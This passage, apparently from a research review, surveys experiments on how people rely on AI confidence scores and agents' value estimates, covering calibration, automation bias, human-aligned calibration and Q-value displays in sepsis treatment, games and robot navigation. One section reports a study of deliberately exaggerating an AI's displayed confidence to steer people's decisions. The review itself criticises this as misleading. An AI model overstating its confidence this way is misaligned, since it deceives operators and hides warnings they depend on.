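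The results are less reliable than a sample of 184 might suggest, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order and some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves. This might explain why automation bias was lowest for medium confidence rather than low. Every piece of advice also had a label, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without labels.

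### Telling people that the score is wrong

A score can also be too high or too low across all cases. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by asking people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

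In the first experiment, 126 people did 10 practice tasks and 30 real ones with an AI that was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They were not told whether any answer was right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. In a second experiment, another 126 people were in the same three groups, but the researchers told them which kind of AI they had and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem.

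In the table, adoption is how often people took the AI's advice. Misuse means taking wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting right advice. The last column gives the improvement over people's first answers.

| Average confidence | Told about it | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
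| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

An average error of only ten points lowered people's accuracy by around five points, though a constant error of that size wouldn't change an agent's own choices.

Telling people about the error didn't help them make significantly better decisions. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often. They may have overcorrected, since the message's example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But overcorrection can't explain the other group, who learned that their AI was better than its scores suggested and still didn't use it significantly more. Both groups lost trust in the AI's predictions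 as well as in its confidence scores, although its accuracy was the same throughout. They seem to have assumed that an AI with inaccurate confidence scores also makes poor predictions.

Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This could happen if people would otherwise reject too much good advice, but the exaggeration would also remove some of the warnings an operator sees.

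### Learning to correct a biased score

People might learn to correct a biased score by themselves if they see enough outcomes. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, people watched moving dots for one second, then saw the AI's guess at the most common colour and its confidence in that guess. They said whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

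The AI was right half the time. Each person saw one of four kinds of confidence score. With the standard score, the AI was more likely right than wrong when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. The fourth kind reversed the scale, so low confidence meant that the AI was probably right.

| Score | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
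|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident scores as with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the displayed confidence c into v, the person's belief that the AI is right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

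Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. After each round, both change in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. A critic learns from its errors in a similar way. At first, when the AI showed 50% confidence, people believed it had about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, so when it showed 50%, people believed it had only about a 13% chance of being right.

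The reversed scale was much harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw it were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, these people ended up ignoring the score rather than inverting it.

A value estimate can behave like a reversed scale. In the earlier hospital example, low values belonged to very sick patients, so operators would have to learn that a low bar usually meant a good recommendation.

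The experiment also made the pattern unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew it could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, which corresponds to an area under the curve of more than 0.99. Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents' forecasts, and the area under the curve never exceeded 0.64. With a signal that weak, most surprises are due to chance, and people need many more cases to find the pattern.

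Operators of slow agents also see far fewer outcomes. If an agent states 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time, an operator would need about 80 outcomes at that confidence level before the gap clearly exceeded chance variation. With one finished task per working day, this would take about four months, and by then the developer might have replaced the agent. Operators who can't see what a rejected recommendation would have achieved could also keep rejecting an underconfident agent's good advice without discovering the mistake. Li and Steyvers's participants, by contrast, found out in every round whether the AI was right, whatever they had decided.

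People may learn the wrong lesson from an outcome that comes only after several decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two advisers trained by reinforcement learning. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and the other how many for attack. Players made a decision every minute and saw the final score after up to seven minutes. The timing of defence mattered most, but after bad games, players who had attacked early often delayed their attacks instead of changing how they defended. The researchers attribute this to the delay, though they didn't test a version with immediate feedback on each decision.

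Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023) found that even a few answers with inaccurate confidence damaged people's trust and performance in a betting game, and that both recovered very slowly. An operator who sees several high-confidence recommendations fail in the first week may therefore discount the display long after the developer has fixed it.

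### The operator's own confidence

Operators have to weigh the agent's confidence against their own. In Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment, the more confident people had been in an answer, the less likely they were to change it. This makes sense if their confidence reflects how likely they are to be right, but the display can interfere with that confidence.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to make 120 income predictions and state their confidence in each. People did the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated overall. People were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy didn't change significantly between the three stages.

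Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and it stayed closer afterwards. This happened whether they made the final decision themselves, shared it with the AI or only watched the AI decide. Some people became more confident and others less. No group made all 120 predictions without an AI, so some of the change could have come from practice or from unusually high and low ratings returning to normal.

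Moving towards the AI's confidence made most participants more overconfident, because 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI while working with it. More accurate people were slightly more confident at first (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer detectable once the AI was involved. Among people who received advice and made the final decision, those with worse-calibrated confidence rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions, though they also accepted incorrect advice less often.

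The AI's confidence also affected how confident people were in the decisions they made with its help. People's average confidence in their final decisions differed from the AI's by 3 points, compared with 8 points for their first answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also significantly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

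People's confidence shifted less toward the AI's when they got feedback on each answer. With feedback, their confidence in the last 40 predictions was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Without feedback, it stayed closer even after the AI was gone. Operators who rarely see outcomes are therefore the most likely to adopt an agent's level of confidence. If the agent's estimates are usually high, these operators may also feel less doubt about their own decisions, including decisions where doubt would have led them to check the recommendation.

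## When better reliance leads to better decisions

Finally, the argument assumes that the operator has a better option than the agent's recommendation when the value estimate is low. Otherwise, an operator who responds to every warning as intended still gains nothing.

### Complementary knowledge

Suppose an agent's confidence is high in half of its cases and low in the other half. Two doctors, Ana and Ben, both follow the agent when its confidence is high and decide for themselves when it is low. Working alone, each is right in 65% of all cases.

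| Agent's confidence | Agent right | Ana right | Ben right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 55% | 50% | 70% |

The agent alone is right 75% of the time. Ana's joint accuracy with it is the average of 95% and 50%, or 72.5%, so she would do better to ignore the warnings. Ben's is 82.5%. They see the same display and respond to it identically, but Ana finds the same cases hard as the agent does, while Ben has complementary knowledge, which means that he knows more where the agent knows less. The gain over the agent alone is

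share of cases flagged × (operator's accuracy − agent's accuracy in those cases)

For Ben this is 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.55), or 7.5 points, and for Ana it is −2.5 points. The people in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment were probably more like Ana, since the confidence score changed their reliance but not their joint accuracy.

Operators can also use outside information to make a better decision. If a blood test raised Ana's accuracy on the doubtful cases from 50% to 70%, the display would be as useful to her as it is to Ben.

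Practice can help too. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked 117 people to predict incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half of them first went through a practice session with feedback on how well their own confidence matched their accuracy. Only this group's final decisions were more accurate than the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to go with whichever was more confident. They rejected good advice less often but followed bad advice about as often. Much of their advantage didn't come from the AI, since their first answers were already right 78% of the time and seeing its advice didn't significantly improve on that.

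### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

An operator who has their own view of a case must combine their own confidence with the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analyse this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give a treatment. They argue that a sensible operator's policy is monotone, meaning that an operator who would treat at one pair of confidences would also treat if either confidence were higher and the other no lower.

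They then prove that every monotone policy can fall short of the best policy, even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the operator's own confidence rises with the true chance that treatment is right. The table gives the chance that treatment is right in an example with four equally common kinds of case.

| | AI's confidence 0.4 | AI's confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator doubtful | 0.55 | 0.30 |
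| Operator sure | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The AI is calibrated, since the columns average 0.40 and 0.60. The operator's confidence is also informative, since the rows average 0.425 and 0.575. The best policy treats only the cases at 0.55 and 0.90 and is right (0.55 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.90)/4 = 72.5% of the time.

But this policy treats when the operator's and the AI's confidence are both low and stops treating when either one rises, which no sensible operator would do. Under a monotone policy, which never stops treating because confidence rises, an operator who treats the cases at 0.55 has to treat everyone and is right only half the time. The best monotone policy treats only when the operator is sure and the AI's confidence is 0.6, and it is right 70% of the time.

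This pattern could arise because the operator has information that the AI lacks. A doctor might doubt the AI's recommendation because an old injury makes a patient's scan look worse than it should. Among such patients, higher confidence from the AI may only mean that the scan is more misleading. The AI's confidence is right on average over all patients, but in the cases the doctor doubts, higher confidence can mean that the AI is more likely to be wrong.

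The loss in the example is small. An operator who ignored the AI would be right 57.5% of the time, and the AI alone 60%, so a monotone policy captures most of the benefit of combining their judgments. The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

### Human alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property that prevents this problem human alignment. Let h be the operator's confidence and a the AI's. The AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the operator's if

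P(treatment is right | h, a) ≤ P(treatment is right | h′, a′) whenever h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′

The rule is that the chance that treatment is right never falls when one or both confidences rise. The example breaks this rule, because the chance falls from 0.55 to 0.30 when the AI becomes more confident and from 0.55 to 0.25 when the operator does. In a weaker version, α-alignment, the chance can fall by up to α, and up to a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of operator confidence can be left out.

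With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is as good as the best policy. With α-alignment, some monotone policy comes close, losing at most 2.5α if a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. That guarantee is weak unless α is very small. In the example, α is 0.30, so the guarantee allows a loss of 75 points, while the actual loss is 2.5 points. Operators also still have to find a good monotone policy, since the guarantee is only that one exists. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make the best policy quicker to learn.

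A developer can produce alignment by calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the operator's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, a doubtful operator would see 55% in place of 0.4 and 30% in place of 0.6, while a sure operator would see 25% in place of 0.4 and 90% in place of 0.6. Anyone who treated whenever the display showed more than 50% would then follow the best policy.

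This requires operators to state their confidence before they see the number, and the developer to have enough past cases at every confidence level. The new number already includes the operator's doubt, so a doubtful doctor who saw 55% and lowered it for that same doubt would count the doubt twice and wrongly withhold treatment.

To see whether alignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People's confidence rose more after advice when the AI's confidence was higher, regardless of their initial confidence, which fits the assumption that they use monotone policies. People with advice did better than the AI's confidence alone only in a task with city photos, where alignment was nearly perfect. With paintings, the largest violation of alignment was only 6 points, but people with advice had an area under the ROC curve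 of 0.82 against the AI's 0.87. Something other than misalignment probably explains most of that gap.

### A card game that varies alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment where they could control alignment. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the game picked one card at random from the whole pile. The player guessed its colour and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise their guess. Players won a point if their final guess was right and lost one if it was wrong.

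The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each number it could show, one pile had more red cards than the number indicated and another had fewer, by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, the bias shifted the cards players saw towards the AI's number. If the pile had more red than the number indicated, each black card was four times as likely to appear as each red one, so players became less confident in red when red was more likely than the AI's number indicated.

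About 100 people played in each of four groups. Another 302 supplied the data for realigning the AI's numbers.

| Cards that players saw | AI's number | Largest violation of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | Original | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | Original | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | Original | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | Realigned | 0.12 |

The researchers counted how often players ended with the better guess, the colour of most cards in the pile. When players started with the worse guess, those in the two best-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. This is a large effect, but the groups saw different cards, so their players may have started with the worse guess for different reasons.

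The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison, because those players saw the same kind of cards and only the AI's numbers differed. Realignment raised the share of better final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this was strong when players started with the better guess and weak when they started with the worse one, which is when a warning would matter.

The theorem doesn't explain the larger effect either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how accurate the best monotone policy would have been in each group, and it barely differed between groups. Players' actual accuracy differed more. One possible reason is that in the better-aligned groups, the AI's guess conflicted with players' first guesses in a wider range of situations, which gave it more chances to correct them.

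### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a developer might help them by displaying the AI's confidence as higher than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes.

1. They recorded how 246 people adjusted their answers after seeing advice.
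2. They trained one small network to predict whether a person would adjust an answer at all, which happened about half the time, and another to predict by how much.
3. They used both networks to find the change to the AI's confidence that should make people's final answers most accurate.

If c is the AI's original confidence in its answer, the displayed confidence d satisfies

log(d/(1 − d)) = α × log(c/(1 − c)) + β

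With α and β both set to 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. The exaggerated confidence improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the experiment with people in the United Kingdom, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

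Suppose a man is 65% sure of his answer and switches only if the AI's confidence in a different answer is at least 10 points higher than his own. If both confidences are calibrated, he should switch when the AI is 70% confident, but he will do so only if the display overstates that confidence as, say, 76%. By the same reasoning, someone who follows the AI too readily would do better with a display that understates its confidence.

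The AI was more accurate than people in all four tasks (90% to 64% for paintings and 78% to 70% for incomes, for example), so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped on average. The gains were larger in the tasks where its advice was more accurate. In the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than people, overconfidence reduced the benefit of its advice.

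Exaggeration is also a bad way to warn operators. With α and β set to 1, the display never shows less than 73%, even when the AI is only guessing.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead people and say the method isn't ready for practical use. They tested no experts, and the "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. They also gave people no feedback on individual answers and assumed people's behaviour wouldn't change. Operators who get feedback might soon learn to correct for the exaggeration, as people did in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

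*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes a related claim about people's confidence in their own judgement. That claim would fit Li and colleagues' finding that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's. An AI that understated its confidence could therefore make overconfident people more realistic, but it would also make its good advice look worse.

### People and AI together across many experiments

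*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, though only 171 include the performance of the AI alone. The table gives average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

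| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice therefore usually helps people, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two would alone. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to this. That is discouraging for confidence displays, but the analysis didn't test them directly, because it compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also can't show whether the displays were any good, because it treats a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones the same as one that separates them well.

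It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
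| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern has a simpler cause, which is that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Someone who ignored the AI would therefore do as well as the better of the two when that was people, but worse when it was the AI. Ignoring the AI can't explain why the bird classifiers did better than either people or the AI alone.

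The experiments may also underestimate what experienced operators can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people were told the right answers. A typical experiment had 30 tasks and no practice. Humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got this feedback (+0.12), and worse when they didn't (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment randomly assigned feedback, so the evidence is only suggestive.

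These averages don't quite measure what matters to an operator who must approve every recommendation anyway. A hospital that can't let an agent treat patients unsupervised needs to know whether doctors decide better with the agent's value estimate than with the recommendation alone. Average accuracy can also hide a benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who makes slightly more mistakes overall may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious ones.

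In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. A system could use a confidence score to divide the work, sending only the doubtful cases to a person. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of such a rule for visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, and people without help on 25%. Twenty people who saw the AI's answer and its probability for every option were right on 60.5%, which was not significantly better than with the answer alone.

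The researchers then applied a rule to those 20 people's answers. If the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large, the rule accepted the AI's answer. Otherwise, it kept the person's answer.

| | Person decides every case | Rule sends doubtful cases to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 76% | 95% |
| Corrected the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 31% |
| Right overall | 60.5% | 69.5% |

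The rule still needs to be tested on new people. If the result holds, the improvement came entirely from stopping people from rejecting right answers. The rule caught fewer of the AI's errors than people did when they decided every case. It would also accept any error the AI made with high confidence, such as KataGo's bad moves when it estimated a 99% chance of winning, before a person saw it.

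## Experiments in which people saw an agent's own estimates

The experiments on confidence scores used systems that answer one question at a time. A few researchers have instead shown people estimates from agents that act over many steps, which is much closer to the hospital display. A direct test would include recommendations that the researchers know to be bad, and would compare how often people reject them with and without the agent's estimate. None of these studies does that, although the robot experiment comes fairly close:

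| Agent's task | People | What they saw | What they did | Known bad recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 24 clinicians | Q-values of five treatments | Chose a treatment | None, because nobody knows the right treatment |
| Strategy game | 124 people with no AI training | Q-values split by type of reward | Predicted and described the agent's behaviour | None |
| Taxi driving, box carrying, HIV drugs | 10 students and 3 HIV researchers | Q-values as coloured squares | Rated or discussed explanations | None |
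| Arcade game | 18 people | Past errors in the agent's value estimates | Rated and predicted the agent's play | None |
| Robot navigation | 155 people recruited online | A label computed from simulated returns | Let the robot drive, steered it or gave up | Some robots drove badly |

### Sepsis treatments ranked by Q-value

Sivaraman and colleagues based their display on the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system that nobody had yet tested on patients. They rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients:

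1. Divide each stay into four-hour windows, and sort the windows into 750 states by vital signs, laboratory results and similar measurements.
2. Define 25 treatments by combining five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors.
3. Estimate from the records what each treatment leads to in each state, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death.
4. Compute the Q-value of each treatment, and recommend the one with the highest value.

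Every patient in a state gets the same Q-values, so a clinician who notices something the 750 states don't capture has good reason to disagree with the bars.

The 24 clinicians worked in intensive care at one American academic hospital system, and 15 were attending physicians, the most senior group. Each made decisions for four past patients on screen while thinking aloud. They had no AI for the first patient. For the second, they read a recommendation in words. For the third, a chart also showed the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's assigned state. For the fourth, the recommendation came with the bar chart of Q-values. The patients were randomly ordered, but every clinician saw the displays in this sequence. For both fluids and vasopressors, clinicians had only three options: start or increase, reduce or stop, or change nothing.

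| Clinicians' choice | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's recommendation | 33% | 42% |
| Same as the majority of attending physicians who had no AI | 63% | 50% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Full agreement with the agent was about the same for all three AI displays, so clinicians followed it about as often when they saw Q-values as when they saw plain words. But there were only 24 decisions per display, so the rise from 33% to 42% amounts to two decisions, and the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. When clinicians using the AI departed from the treatment that most attending physicians chose, they generally didn't adopt the agent's instead. Only six of those 36 decisions fully matched its recommendation.

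The Q-values didn't clearly improve clinicians' opinions of the agent either. On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the chart of measurements 0.83 points higher than plain words for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for its effect on confidence, but they didn't rate the Q-value chart significantly higher than plain words on either scale. Their confidence in their own choices didn't differ significantly between displays. They rated cases as 1.08 points harder with the Q-value chart than with no AI, possibly because the chart made them reconsider, which would be useful if the recommendation was bad, or just because they had more to read.

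In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Twelve sometimes took part of it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressors, which the researchers call negotiation. Three either followed it completely or made their own decision, and two always accepted at least part of it. One clinician gave up a plan to restart vasopressors because of the agent's recommendation and the chart's colours, which showed that few others had restarted them. Another asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and then followed the score. The score was a Q-value, which is a prediction and not a record of past outcomes, so this clinician probably gave it more weight than it deserved.

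Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient next, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. At a real bedside, clinicians could respond better to a low value by running such tests. The tests weren't available in the experiment, so its results may understate how useful a warning would be.

The study can't show whether Q-values help clinicians catch errors, mainly because nobody knows which recommendations were errors. The researchers picked moments when the agent disagreed with what clinicians had most often done in the same state, but either treatment could have been the better one. Judged against the majority of attending physicians, the agent was right for two patients and wrong for two. But each of the 15 attending physicians saw only one patient without AI, so each majority is based on the decisions of about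 four people.

The fixed order is another problem, because by the time clinicians saw the Q-values, they had practised on three patients and formed an opinion of the agent. During the study, one clinician described "rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". The chart also combined the agent's values with other clinicians' habits, so any effect could have come from either.

The paper only compares one display with another, so it doesn't show whether clinicians followed the agent less when its values were low or close together.

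### Whether value estimates help people understand an agent

Other studies asked whether an agent's estimates help people understand how it behaves, which might help them spot its mistakes. A single Q-value gives the agent's estimate of how good an action is, but not the reasons for that estimate. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) therefore split the Q-value into parts in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack something in one of four quarters of a map. It made a separate prediction for each of six kinds of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damaging a friendly one. The six predictions add up to the Q-value, so an attack with predictions of +120, −30 and four zeros has a Q-value of 90.

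About a quarter of the 124 participants saw these predictions as bars for each possible attack. Another quarter saw heat maps of the parts of the game that most affected the predictions, a quarter saw both, and a quarter saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did along with any bars or maps their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. People who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who didn't.

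In the most relevant result, the agent's Q-values often wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent apparently never attacked an ally if it had another choice. But during training it had sometimes attacked at random to explore, so it had learned the value of a policy that included random attacks it no longer made.

All eight people who pointed out this error had seen the bars. If the bars had made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But the researchers looked for 18 different features in people's descriptions, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference this large by chance. Nearly nine in ten people who saw the bars didn't mention the error.

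This is still encouraging evidence that people with no AI training can find a fault by looking at an agent's value estimates. But the fault was only in the estimates, so an operator who stopped trusting the agent because of it would have rejected good attacks.

The bars didn't reliably help people predict what the agent would do. People saw each set of bars only after making their prediction, so they had to learn from earlier sets. They showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions. In three situations, people with both bars and heat maps made the worst predictions, and people with neither made the best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for everyone else combined.

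PolicyExplainer, a tool by Mishra and colleagues, shows Q-values as colours instead of bars. Each available action appears as a shaded square, and people can click on the squares to ask why the agent chose one action over another. Ten computer-science students compared the tool's answers with written explanations from an earlier method. They found PolicyExplainer's answers easier to understand and said these increased their trust more. Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines also tried the tool on drug recommendations and found it easy to use, though one suggested showing confidence instead of Q-values.

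The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they made better decisions. In one example, a robot has to bring two boxes to a goal and can hold both, but its policy is to carry one at a time. It loses a point for every step, so fetching both boxes in one trip should earn more. Yet when the robot passes the second box with room to carry it, picking it up has a slightly lower Q-value than moving on. All ten students found this task the most interesting, and the tool's answers helped them understand the robot's behaviour. But the Q-values support what appears to be a mistake, much as KataGo's estimates supported its losing moves, so an operator who trusted them would have let the robot continue.

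A display could also show how accurate an agent's estimates have been. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one for Amidar, an arcade game in which the player collects points while avoiding enemies. The agent played well in situations like those in its training, but did much worse if the researchers removed a single enemy. The display plots two numbers for each moment of a game:

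- the gap between the agent's value estimate and the return it actually collected
- the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in training

It also indicates whether the agent would keep at least 75% of its usual score after small changes to the game. The researchers had to run each game to its end to calculate the first number, so an operator couldn't see it in time to act.

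Eighteen people watched recordings of three agents, some with this display and some without. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.3 with the display and 2.6 without it. The abstract calls this increase significant, but it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Acceptance was significantly higher with the display, at 4.0 against 2.7. However, acceptance was measured with questions about whether the interface helped people understand the agent, so an interface with no explanations was likely to score badly. When people had to predict how the agents would do in 36 situations, the display made no significant difference. If a display makes people more willing to accept a fragile agent but doesn't help them predict when it will fail, it could increase overreliance.

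### How a robot's self-confidence is computed

Robotics researchers have studied the decision whether to let a machine carry on, which is closer to the decision an operator faces. Israelsen and colleagues call their framework Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The table lists the five factors described earlier, with an example of what would lower each one for their doughnut-delivery truck.

| Factor | Example of something that lowers it |
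|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | The dispatcher's instructions leave the rewards uncertain |
| Model and data validity | The model represents time and distance too coarsely |
| Solver quality | The planner examines too few possible futures |
| Outcome assessment | The dispatcher sets a tighter deadline |
| Past experience | The truck did badly on the same roads before |

Outcome assessment uses the same returns as a value estimate. Israelsen and colleagues argue that the value alone isn't enough, because an average hides the spread of possible results. Its scale also depends on rewards that designers adjust until the agent behaves well. Their alternative works like this:

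1. The user sets a threshold, z*, which is the lowest acceptable return.
2. The software simulates the task many times and records each return.
3. It averages the amount by which returns exceed z*, counting lower returns as zero. Call this U.
4. It averages the amount by which returns fall short of z*, counting higher returns as zero. Call this L.
5. It reports (U − L)/(U + L), which runs from −1 to +1.

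The truck had two routes with an expected return of 400. One was a certain delivery worth 400, and the other had a 90% chance of a return of 600 and a 10% chance of −1,400. With a threshold of 0, the results are:

| Route | Expected return | U | L | Outcome assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain delivery | 400 | 400 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Faster route | 400 | 540 | 140 | 0.59 |

The outcome assessment therefore distinguishes two routes that would have equal bars on a value display. It is still closely related to a value estimate, because U − L always equals the expected return minus the threshold. The assessment divides that difference by the average distance between the returns and the threshold.

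The score can also mislead operators. The faster route succeeds 90% of the time but scores 0.59, so anyone who reads the score as a probability of success would underestimate the route's chances. The score can also hide rare disasters. Equal chances of +25 and −5 score 0.67, and so does a 98% chance of +10 with a 2% chance of −98. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest several variations, such as giving large gains and losses more weight or using more than one threshold.

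The simulated returns also come from the agent's own model of the world, so if a hazard is missing from that model, neither the plan nor the forecast will account for it.

### Reports before a task

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether outcome assessments help people decide when to let a robot drive. The 155 participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid. It lost 1 point per move, gained 100 at the goal and lost 100 if it fell into a crater, which ended the task. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it themselves or abort, and they could switch control at any time.

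The conditions were favourable for a warning to be useful. The report contained information that people lacked, because the robot had a policy for the exact layout while people saw only the area around it and the squares it had already explored. People could also do better in dangerous places by taking control, since patches of debris could push the robot onto a neighbouring square only when it was driving itself.

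Before a task, the software simulated it 100 times, computed the outcome assessment with a threshold of 0 and converted the result into one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 30 moves 80% of the time, for a return of 70, and otherwise falls into a crater after 10 moves, for a return of −110. By Israelsen and colleagues' formula, the outcome assessment is 0.44 and the label is "good". If success and failure are equally likely, the assessment is −0.22 and the label is "fair", which might sound better to an operator than it should for a robot that fails half the time.

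Each person did about eight tasks, half of them with reports. Some people got real reports, while others got random labels. Some had a robot that followed its policy, and others had one that moved at random about half the time. Everyone started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting or 0.1 for each move they steered. Aborting was therefore better than letting the robot drive only if the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing.

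People failed significantly less often with real reports than with no reports. They also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so they probably avoided some failures by giving up. The reports had a smaller effect than the robot's driving, with effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the paper's test statistic implies only about 0.15 for the reports. The analysis also treats all the tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value suggests.

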